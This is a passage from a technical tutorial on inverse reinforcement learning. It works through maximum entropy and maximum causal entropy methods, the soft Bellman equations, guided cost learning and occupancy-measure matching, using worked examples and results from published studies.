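The reward can also change without changing the behaviour. If the single feature is "takes the direct road" instead of "passes through C", the weight is −ln 2 and every route keeps its probability. The Pittsburgh study has a similar ambiguity, because the miles on each type of road and the miles in each speed class both add up to the length of the trip. Adding a constant to every road-type weight and subtracting it from every speed weight therefore leaves the reward of every path unchanged.

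Snoswell and colleagues describe the method as a way to find "a most non-committal reward function". That wording is easy to misread, because the entropy measures how widely probability is spread over paths, so the predicted behaviour is non-committal rather than the reward. The reward is a single list of weights with no measure of uncertainty. Expressing doubt about it requires a distribution over rewards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's approach.

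### Computing the averages without listing the paths

The gradient requires the model's average feature counts over all paths. The driver has only three paths, but a grid of streets ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and far more with detours. Ziebart and colleagues compute the averages with dynamic programming, which solves a small problem once for each state and reuses the answers. Modelling route choice without listing the routes goes back to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971, according to *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019).

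The 2008 algorithm attaches rewards to states, but its steps are easier to follow with rewards attached to actions. It has a backward pass and a forward pass. For each state s, the backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination.

1. Set Z to 1 at the destination.
2. Work backwards. An action a that leads from s to s′ contributes Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′), and Z(s) is the sum of these contributions over all actions in s.
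3. The probability of action a in state s is Z(s, a) / Z(s).

The forward pass uses these probabilities to find out how often the model visits each state.

4. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state.
5. Pass each state's probability on to the next states in the proportions from step 3, and repeat for a fixed large number of steps.
6. Add up each state's probabilities over time to get its expected number of visits, and multiply by the features to get the model's averages.

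On the driver's map with θ = ln 2, Z(B) is 1. Each road out of C contributes 1, so Z(C) is 2. At A, the direct road contributes 1 and the road to C contributes 2 × 2 = 4, so Z(A) is 5. At A, the model assigns probability 4/5 to the road to C, and at C it assigns probability 1/2 to each road out of C.

The backward pass resembles ordinary route planning. A planner computes the best total reward available from each state by taking the maximum over actions. Writing V(s) for ln Z(s), step 2 becomes

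V(s) = ln Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)),

which replaces the maximum with a smoother function that gives some credit to every alternative. Both roads out of C have a reward of 0, so a planner would value C at 0. Here its value is ln 2, and the whole of that comes from having two roads.

Loops complicate the sum Z, because a driver who can circle the block has infinitely many paths. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z can be infinite even when every step has a negative reward. For example, if each extra step doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by 0.6, their total weight grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Ziebart and colleagues also note that Z is finite at the maximum entropy reward weights when every demonstration reaches its destination in a finite number of steps.

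### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the records to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. All drivers shared one set of weights. To save computation, the program compared each recorded trip with only a limited class of reasonably good paths.

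Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The action-based model, which Ramachandran and Amir used, appears twice in the results, once with its most probable path and once with the best path under its learned weights. The simplest baseline always predicts the fastest route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability |
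|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt was best on every measure, and the paper reports the differences as statistically significant. The differences in route distance are small. MaxEnt improved on the fastest route by 6.41 percentage points, and the action-based model's lowest-cost path improved on it by 5.36, so most of the gain came from learning drivers' costs at all and about a sixth from the change of model. The advantage in log-probability is larger. MaxEnt assigned a typical recorded trip nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

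To interpret the weights, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. The model also added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

A model that assigns probabilities to paths can also predict a driver's destination. Suppose a taxi has driven from its starting point to x. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z(x)/Z(start), with both sums computed for that destination. If the taxi has driven far west, an eastern destination is usually harder to reach than it was at the start, so the ratio for that destination is small. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with five destinations around the city.

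Later studies make the advantage over the action-based model look less dependable. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared the same approaches on trips by Google Maps users in several metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that each model predicted exactly. Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route was exactly right for 40.3 per cent of these routes.

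| Model | Linear reward | Neural network plus sparse linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-based | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| MaxEnt | 45.2% | 50.1% |

MaxEnt and the action-based model performed almost equally well, though the action-based model did slightly better for two-wheelers with the richer reward. With a linear reward, the action-based model also assigned the recorded driving trips a higher probability than MaxEnt did, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. Changing the form of the reward mattered far more than changing the choice model, which is consistent with the effect of adding the driver's second feature.

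Snoswell and colleagues retested the method on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a road network about as large as Pittsburgh's. Their implementation of the 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much distance as always taking the shortest route. A model with random weights also did much worse than the shortest route. Their own algorithm, which fits the same MaxEnt model, did better than the shortest route. They blame the approximation the 2008 algorithm uses to compute its averages, which they prove introduces an error when transitions are random. The Porto result is therefore stronger evidence against the original algorithm than against the maximum entropy principle.

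### When the number of paths matters

The strongest case for counting whole paths comes from comparing a trip from A to B with the return trip. From A to B, label bias makes the action-based model assign unequal probabilities to three equally good routes. On the way back, all three roads leave from the same junction, so the same model gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route one third in both directions.

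However, counting paths makes the inferred reward depend on how many paths there are. If the map lacked road 2 but the driver still went through C on 80 per cent of trips, e^θ / (1 + e^θ) would have to equal 0.8. Then e^θ would be 4 and the weight on C would be ln 4, twice as large as before. In general, with k equivalent roads out of C, e^θ is 4/k. With four roads the driver appears indifferent to C, and with ten the weight is −0.92, so the driver appears to dislike it. Drawing the two carriageways of road 1 as separate roads would change what the observer concludes about the driver, as would the choice of which "reasonably good" paths to include in training.

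The action-based model gives ln 4 on all these maps because it values C by the best road out of it, and extra copies of that road don't change that value. It has the same weakness at A, where a second direct road would change its result.

Which model is right depends on why the driver's choices vary. Suppose each route has a hidden advantage that changes from day to day, such as light traffic, and the driver always takes the best route. If these advantages are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the driver's choices match the MaxEnt formula exactly. Two roads out of C then give the driver two chances of a good route, and the second chance adds an average benefit of ln 2. But if the variation comes from traffic on the way to C, it affects both routes equally and the second road adds no benefit.

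Transport researchers have models for the cases in between. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, recursive route-choice models can be read as entropy-regularised inverse control under suitable assumptions, and an extension called nested recursive logit lets the amount of random variation differ from place to place. On the driver's map, if μ is the scale of the variation at C relative to that at A, the bonus for having two roads is μ ln 2 and the inferred weight on C is ln 4 − μ ln 2. This weight matches the MaxEnt answer when μ is 1 and approaches the action-based answer as μ shrinks to 0. The ten trips cannot determine μ, but closing road 2 for a while could, because the share of trips through C would fall to 67 per cent if μ is 1 and stay at 80 per cent if μ is 0.

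In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with people, but added paths instead of removing them. They were testing what roboticists call the Boltzmann model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(reward), as in MaxEnt. They asked 80 people, recruited online, to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had two more paths on the right, very similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicts a drop to 23 per cent in the share going left, but the actual share was 41 per cent.

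Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by its similarity to all the available paths:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(reward of ζ) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′),

where the sum runs over all paths ζ′ and s measures how alike the features of two paths are. The driver's two routes through C have identical recorded features, so each counts as half an option. The inferred weight on C is then ln 4, however many roads lead out of C.

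In the experiment, LESS predicted that 47.5 per cent would still go left. The observed 41 per cent differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though it is somewhat below the latter and only 37 people made the second choice. In the nested model, 41 per cent corresponds to a μ of about 0.24, with a wide margin of error. The result is good evidence that people do not treat near-copies of a path as fully separate options, at least when they choose from a few drawn lines, a kind of choice that Bobu and colleagues themselves call simplistic.

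LESS requires the observer to decide what makes two paths similar. If the observer adds the feature for road 1, the two routes through C are no longer identical and the weights change again. Comparing whole paths also rules out the simple backward pass, so Bobu and colleagues worked with samples of paths instead. When they inferred preferences from single demonstrations on a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model in two of three tasks, mainly when the samples were small. It gave less consistent answers than the Boltzmann model when they pooled the demonstrations of all 12 participants.

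## Random outcomes and causal entropy

So far, each of the driver's actions has had one certain outcome, so choosing the actions also determined the path. When outcomes are random, the path depends on both the driver's actions and chance. Maximising the entropy of the distribution over paths then spreads probability over the random outcomes as well as the driver's choices.

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action that always earns 0 and a gamble that earns +3 or −3 with equal chance. Both earn 0 on average. The three possible paths are playing safe, gambling and winning, and gambling and losing. With the odds of the gamble fixed, path entropy is highest when each path has a probability of one third, which means gambling two thirds of the time. The agent gambles more often than it plays safe only because the gamble has more possible outcomes. If the gamble had nine equally likely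 outcomes, all worth 0, maximizing path entropy would mean gambling 90 per cent of the time.

### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues handled random outcomes somewhat differently in 2008. They imagined that chance settles the outcome of every action in advance. The environment is then deterministic and the path formula applies, so one can average the resulting distributions over all the ways the outcomes might fall. This average is generally intractable. To simplify it, they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function Z is the same however the outcomes fall. The result is

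P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z × Π P(s′ | s, a),

where Π stands for the product over all transitions along the path.

In the example, the safe path has a weight of 1, winning has a weight of ½e³ (about 10.04), and losing has a weight of ½e⁻³ (about 0.02). The weights of the two gambling paths add up to cosh 3, about 10.07, so the model predicts the gamble with probability cosh 3 / (1 + cosh 3), or about 0.91.

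The model also gives winning a probability of about 0.91, although no policy can win more than half the time. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent accepting a penalty to ignore the environment's true randomness. The penalty for a transition is −ln P(s′ | s, a), which is only 0.69 for an even chance, and here the agent accepts it in exchange for a reward of 3.

Increasing the possible loss barely changes the prediction, because the weight of a losing path is already close to zero. If the loss grows from 3 to 100, the predicted share of gambles falls only from 90.96 to 90.94 per cent, although the gamble now loses 48.5 on average. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, with a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that leads half the time to a disaster worth −100. The older model still favours the shortcut if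 the agent discounts the future steeply enough.

The assumption about Z fails badly here. Z is 1 + e³, about 21, if the gamble will win, and 1 + e⁻³, about 1.05, if it will lose. With stakes of 0.3 instead of 3, the two values are 2.35 and 1.74, and the model predicts the gamble 51 per cent of the time, which is nearly right.

Computing the average without the approximation would not solve the problem, because the average describes an agent that acts as if it knew the outcome beforehand. This agent gambles 95 per cent of the time when the gamble is going to win and 5 per cent when it is going to lose. Overall it gambles 50 per cent of the time, but only because the stakes are symmetrical. If the loss were 6 instead of 3, it would still gamble 48 per cent of the time, although the gamble would lose 1.5 on average.

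These errors carry over to the inferred reward. Suppose an expert gambles half the time, and an observer who knows what the winnings are worth wants to know whether the expert also enjoys gambling for its own sake. The 2008 approximation needs a weight of −2.31 on the act of gambling to explain the even split. The observer would conclude that the expert strongly dislikes gambling, when the expert is indifferent between two actions that earn the same on average.

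### Causal entropy

The remedy is to measure only the randomness in the agent's choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the expectation is over the trajectories that the policy produces. It adds up the uncertainty about each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Ziebart and colleagues took the concept from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback.

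The chain rule for entropy shows how this differs from the Shannon entropy of a trajectory. Without discounting, and with a fixed starting state,

H(trajectory) = Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ H(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum is the uncertainty about where each action leads, and the second is the causal entropy. The table gives both sums for the gamble.

| Probability of gambling | Causal entropy | Entropy of outcomes | Total |
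|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |
| 2/3 | 0.637 | 0.462 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The total is highest at two thirds, while the causal entropy is highest at one half. If every outcome is certain, the first sum is zero and the two measures are equal, so the results for the original driver don't change.

Another candidate, ordinary conditional entropy, measures uncertainty about the actions given all the states, including later ones. In the gamble, the final state reveals which action the agent took, so this entropy is zero for every policy and cannot be used to choose among them.

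### The MCE IRL problem

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy π that maximises

H(A‖S)

subject to

E_π[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E_expert[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)],

with the action probabilities in each state adding up to 1. The transition probabilities are fixed. The method chooses a policy, while the 2008 method chose a distribution over paths, so the solution cannot include luck that no policy could produce.

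The worst-case argument for maximum entropy also applies to causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the MCE policy minimises the worst-case expected log loss when predicting each action from what has happened so far, given the transition probabilities and the expert's feature expectations. They note that the older approach lacks this guarantee. In his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart also applied the principle to the movements of pedestrians indoors and to multi-player games.

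Whether the optimisation problem is convex depends on the choice of variables, which is why Ziebart and colleagues call it convex while Gleave and Toyer say that in general it isn't. Convexity matters because a convex problem has no inferior local solutions. Feature expectations depend on products of action probabilities at successive steps, so they are not linear in the individual probabilities π(a | s). They are linear in the products themselves, which are the variables in the 2010 proof.

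### The soft Bellman equations

As in the derivation of the path formula, each feature constraint gets a multiplier, and θ is the list of multipliers. For a given θ, the expert's feature expectations are constants, so the policy has to maximise

E_π[Σ γᵗ (θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))].

The objective is expected reward plus causal entropy, where the reward is r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). Planning backwards from the end of the task gives the solution.

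1. Let V(s) be the highest total of future reward and entropy that the agent can expect from state s. Taking action a and acting well afterwards is worth

   Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

2. In state s, choose the action probabilities to maximise Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)].

3. Add a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a | s) to zero:

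   Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s) − 1 + μ = 0.

4. Each probability is therefore proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Normalising gives

   π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations, and π is the soft-optimal policy. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives the Bellman equations of ordinary planning. In a task with a fixed number of steps, V, Q and π can also depend on how many steps remain.

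In the gamble, Q is 0 for both actions, so the soft-optimal policy takes each with probability one half. The 2008 algorithm does the same calculation, except that it replaces the average Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) with ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), which is never smaller and is larger whenever the outcomes differ in value. When the stakes are small, the excess is about half the variance of V(s′), so the algorithm in effect adds a reward for risk.

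The difference is smaller when the random outcome matters less. Suppose roadworks close road 2 on half the days and the driver finds out only on reaching C. The value of arriving at C is ln 2 when both roads are open and 0 when only one is, so it averages about 0.35. If the driver still goes through C on 80 per cent of trips, θ + ½ ln 2 must equal ln 4, so the weight on passing through C is 1.04, compared with 0.98 under the 2008 approximation.

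### Learning the weights

The search for the weights, called dual ascent, works much as it did for paths. Each round solves the soft Bellman equations, runs the resulting policy forward to get its feature expectations, and changes each weight in proportion to the expert's expectation minus the policy's.

With the roadworks and a starting weight of zero, the policy goes through C on 58.6 per cent of trips. The expert does so on 80 per cent, so the weight rises. At the solution, the multipliers are the reward weights for which the matching policy is soft-optimal. Gleave and Toyer say this "somewhat" justifies reading them as a reward. This reading is based on the resemblance between the soft Bellman equations and ordinary planning, and it doesn't establish that the expert has such weights in mind.

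Luck in the recorded outcomes can prevent the method from finding any solution. Suppose the expert gambles ten times and wins seven, so the average winnings are 1.2. Every policy has expected winnings of zero, so none can match that average, and the weight on winnings would grow forever. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by computing the expert's expectations from the known transition probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes. The expert's expected winnings are then zero, which the policy matches whatever the weight on winnings, so these ten gambles provide no information about how much the expert likes to win.

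### Rewards that are not linear

Maximum likelihood estimation again leads to the same update, and it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so only the action probabilities matter for the fit. Their logarithms, discounted like the rewards, add up to

Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)].

Replacing Q with its definition introduces the value of each next state. On average over many demonstrations, it cancels the −V term from the following step. What remains, apart from a constant, is

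L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − V_θ(s₀).

A reward function therefore fits well if the expert's return is high compared with the soft value of the starting state. Making every trajectory more rewarding by the same amount raises both terms equally and gains nothing. The gradient is

∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)].

For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is the list of features and this is the dual ascent update. But r_θ can also be a neural network with parameters θ. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original argument from maximum entropy and feature matching then no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice. A network can represent many more rewards than a short list of features can, so more rewards will fit the same demonstrations.

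### Early tests of the causal version

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the older one in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent had a fixed probability, between 0.2 and 1, of succeeding when it tried to move, and it liked or disliked sharing a cell with each of the others. The models learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in another. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. The simulated agents planned with the true odds, as the causal model assumes. The result therefore confirms that the older model is inaccurate for such agents, but it does not show how people treat risk.

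They also trained on five simulated helicopter flights, made by adding noise to a hovering controller. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal method learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost.

### The inner loop

Solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every update of the weights is feasible on a grid or a road map, where dynamic programming can visit every state. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Dividing each variable into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states, and the engineer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities either. The sum over paths in Z is then impossible to compute exactly.

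*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the linear reward with a neural network but keeps the inner loop. The program computes a reward for every state, solves the soft Bellman equations and compares how often the expert and the resulting policy visit each state. It then passes the differences back through the network to adjust its parameters. Despite the method's name, the planning step uses the causal form of the equations.

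"Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its neural network only on two artificial grid worlds, with demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. In Binaryworld, the harder of the two, every cell is red or blue. A cell has a positive reward if exactly four of the nine cells in the three-by-three block around it are blue, a negative reward if exactly five are, and otherwise none. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this rule, because each extra blue cell changes the sum by a fixed amount. The network learned the rule and outperformed linear MaxEnt and two earlier non-linear methods, including on new maps. On Objectworld, it needed more demonstrations to match a method based on Gaussian processes, which favour smooth reward functions. The network overcame the limits of linear rewards but did not reduce the computation needed for planning.

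### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, addressed the cost of planning by estimating Z from samples. Their method uses importance sampling, which draws paths from a convenient distribution q and corrects for the choice of q by dividing by each path's probability:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ),

where the sum runs over the M sampled paths.

On the driver's original map with θ = ln 2, the direct road has a weight of 1 and each of the two routes through C has a weight of 2, so Z is 5. If q picks the three routes equally often, a sampled direct trip contributes 3 and any other trip contributes 6, for an average of 5. If q instead picks the direct road 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, a direct trip contributes 1.02 and any other trip contributes 200. The long-run average is still 5, but ten samples have an 82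 per cent chance of containing only direct trips, which gives an estimate of 1.02.

The best choice of q is proportional to exp(r(ζ)), because every sample then contributes exactly 5. On this map, the soft-optimal policy produces that distribution, so finding the best q would mean solving the problem that sampling was meant to avoid. Finn and colleagues instead approach the best q gradually. They run the current policy on the robot, add the new trajectories to a pool of samples, and use the pool to update the reward. A few steps of reinforcement learning then improve the policy under the new reward and make the next samples more useful. This method updates the reward during a single policy search, while earlier methods had to solve for a policy at every reward update.

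A flexible reward can grow without limit where the samples have gaps. If the pool contains only direct trips, raising the reward for C increases the estimated likelihood of the demonstrations without changing the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches of samples, and they prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

They also added two penalties to make the problem less ambiguous. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory. The other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, on the assumption that an expert makes continual progress towards a goal. This extra assumption about what the expert wants is reasonable for putting a plate in a rack, but would not suit a task such as patrolling a building.

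In simulation, the method learned to steer around obstacles, reach with a three-link arm and insert a peg with a seven-jointed arm. It could generally learn harder tasks than two earlier sampling methods, which did not adapt q and mostly failed to improve with more samples. On a PR2, a two-armed research robot, people demonstrated each of two tasks 25 to 30 times by guiding the arm by hand. The table gives the success rates.

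| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy from the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring almonds, simple cost | 0% | 0% | – |

Relative entropy IRL was the better of the two earlier methods in the simulations. The "simple cost" was a quadratic function of the robot's measurements, without a neural network. With a cost that the researchers wrote by hand for the dish task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

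The last column matters most for anyone who wants a reusable reward. Finn and colleagues trained new policies for new positions of the rack or cup without relearning the cost. This worked for the dish, but pouring succeeded only about a third of the time. They concluded that for complex skills the cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is a practical way to get a working robot, but it gives up reusing the reward in new situations, which is the usual reason for inferring one.

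Guided cost learning also returns to the original path formula, which Gleave and Toyer say is well founded only when outcomes are certain. This may do little harm with a precise robot arm, but the risk-seeking error can reappear when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

### Avoiding repeated planning

Many later methods also alternate reward updates with small policy improvements instead of solving a full planning problem between updates. GAIL works this way, with a classifier in place of the reward. Gleave and Toyer also describe adversarial methods related to guided cost learning, one of which doesn't require importance sampling.

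Another approach, inverse soft Q-learning, rearranges the first soft Bellman equation to

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The program learns Q directly from the demonstrations. Simple formulas give V and the soft-optimal policy from Q, so there is no inner planning problem, and the equation above gives the reward that Q implies. However, almost any Q implies some reward. If the program makes the expert's actions probable without restricting that reward, it is doing behavioural cloning, which only copies actions.

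## Matching occupancy measures without choosing a reward

All these methods produce a reward along the way, even when nobody wants anything from it except a policy. Ho and Ermon showed that it is possible to describe the policy that comes out of MCE IRL followed by reinforcement learning without mentioning a reward at all. Their description uses the occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times a policy visits each state-action pair:

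ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. The original driver's ten trips, with γ = 1, give these values:

| State and action | Expected number per trip |
|---|---|
| At A, direct road | 0.2 |
| At A, road to C | 0.8 |
| At C, road 1 | 0.7 |
| At C, road 2 | 0.1 |

The values of the occupancy measure add up to 1.8, the average number of steps in a trip. In an endless task with discounting, the total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, and many papers multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ to turn it into a probability distribution.

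### Flow constraints

Some lists of numbers cannot be the occupancy measure of any policy. If the road to C had a value of 0.5 and the roads out of C added up to 0.8, cars would have to appear at C from nowhere. A valid occupancy measure has no negative entries and satisfies a flow constraint for every state s:

Σ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

The first sum runs over the actions in s and the second over all pairs (s′, a′) that can lead to s. The left side counts departures from s, and the right side counts trips that start there plus discounted arrivals. For the driver, the two values at A must add up to 1, and the two values at C must add up to the value for the road to C.

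These constraints are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat faces (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026). For the driver's map, this region is a triangle. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that always takes one of the three routes, and the occupancy measure of the recorded trips is a point inside the triangle.

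### One policy for each occupancy measure

Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′).

At C this gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for road 1, as recorded. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proved that this always works. The proof follows, with the last step shortened.

1. Take any ρ that satisfies the flow constraints, and define π by the division above.
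2. Multiplying the flow constraint for s by π(a | s) gives ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) [p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)].
3. The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equations, because they only count first visits and later arrivals.
4. The equations have only one solution. The difference between two solutions would have to equal γ times itself carried forward one step under π. Carrying it forward cannot increase its total absolute size, and γ is below 1, so the difference is zero.

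The driver's γ is 1, but every trip ends within two steps, so one can compute the values directly from the start.

The division gives 0/0 for a state that the policy never reaches. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) assign equal probabilities to the actions in such states and note that this choice is arbitrary. An occupancy measure therefore determines the policy only in the states that the policy visits.

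The result also removes the need for Abbeel and Ng's mixtures of policies. Syed and colleagues average the occupancy measures of the policies in a mixture and divide as above, which gives a single policy with the same expected return. But the single policy may lose patterns that span several steps. Suppose a courier passes two junctions in a row, each offering a left and a right road to the same place. On half of all days the courier goes left twice, and on the other half right twice. The single policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each junction, regardless of the earlier choice, so on half of all days it takes one left and one right, which the courier never does. The courier's behaviour and the single policy nevertheless have the same occupancy measure. To preserve the pattern, the modeller has to include the first turn in the state.

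### The same return under every reward

The expected return of a policy is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it:

E_π[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).

A learner with the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the same return as the expert, whatever the reward is, as long as the environment doesn't change. This includes rewards that the recorded feature doesn't capture, such as the bakery on road 1.

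If the occupancy measures match only approximately, the two returns differ by at most the largest absolute reward times the total absolute difference between the measures. A policy that splits the trips through C evenly is off by 0.3 on each of the two roads, a total of 0.6. With rewards between −1 and 1, its return is therefore at most 0.6 below the driver's, and the gap is exactly 0.6 if road 1 has reward 1 and road 2 has reward −1.

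### What comes out of IRL followed by reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon give the IRL step a regulariser ψ(r), a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. The penalties that Finn and colleagues put on their cost functions are one example. With ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and r · ρ for the sum of r(s, a) ρ(s, a), IRL looks for the reward that minimises

ψ(r) + max over π of [H(π) + r · ρ_π] − r · ρ_E,

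where H is the causal entropy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximises H(π) + r · ρ_π for the chosen reward. (Ho and Ermon write costs, so their signs are reversed.) Their proof goes through five steps.

1. Replace policies by occupancy measures. The set of valid measures is convex, and causal entropy, as a function of ρ, is strictly concave.
2. IRL is now a contest over a single function, L(ρ, r) = H(ρ) + r · (ρ − ρ_E) + ψ(r). For each reward, the best ρ makes L as large as possible, and IRL picks the reward that keeps this maximum as low as possible.
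3. L is concave in ρ and convex in r, so a minimax theorem applies. Choosing ρ first and r second gives the same value as choosing them in the opposite order.
4. For a fixed ρ, the lowest value of L is H(ρ) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), where ψ*(x) is the maximum over all rewards of r · x − ψ(r). This function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Here it measures the largest advantage that any reward can give the expert over the learner, after subtracting the penalty on that reward.
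5. The best ρ and the best r form a saddle point, so this ρ also maximises L for the reward that IRL chose. Strict concavity leaves only one maximiser, and reinforcement learning must find it.

The whole procedure therefore produces the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

One can search for this policy directly, without choosing a reward. The function ψ* penalises the mismatch between the two occupancy measures, and the regulariser determines which mismatches it penalises most.

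A simple choice is ψ(r) = (c/2) Σ r(s, a)², which penalises large rewards. Its conjugate is the sum of squared mismatches divided by 2c. On the driver's data, the resulting policy depends on c:

| c | Direct | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 62% | 16% |
| 1 | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With a heavy penalty on rewards, entropy dominates and the policy spreads the trips evenly. As the penalty shrinks, the policy approaches the recorded shares. The reward for each step equals the remaining mismatch divided by the penalty weight c, so with c = 0.1 it is about 0.76 for road 1 and −0.60 for road 2.

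With no regulariser at all, ψ* is zero for an exact match and infinite for anything else. The problem becomes

maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state and action.

Only one occupancy measure satisfies these constraints, so maximizing entropy does not change the solution. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints, as the feature weights were in the earlier derivations. One valid set of multipliers is r(s, a) = ln π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For the driver, this gives rewards of −0.13 for road 1 and −2.08 for road 2, which restate the driver's behaviour without explaining it further. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero, and the soft-optimal policy is the recorded one.

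### What the proof requires

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, the expert's true occupancy measure, and exact solutions to both optimisation problems. It lets the reward be any function of state and action. The regulariser must be convex over this space of functions, which is a mild condition, but when a neural network represents the reward, the problem is not convex in the network's parameters. Ho and Ermon's experiments use neural networks in continuous environments, where the theorem is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it will match the expert's occupancy measure.

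An optimal reward must also exist. If the driver had taken road 1 on all eight visits to C, exact matching would require a soft-optimal policy that never takes road 2, and no finite reward produces one. A gap of 10 between the two rewards still leaves road 2 with a probability of about 0.00005, and a larger gap always fits the demonstrations better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour deal with this by explicitly assuming that the expert is optimal for some permitted reward.

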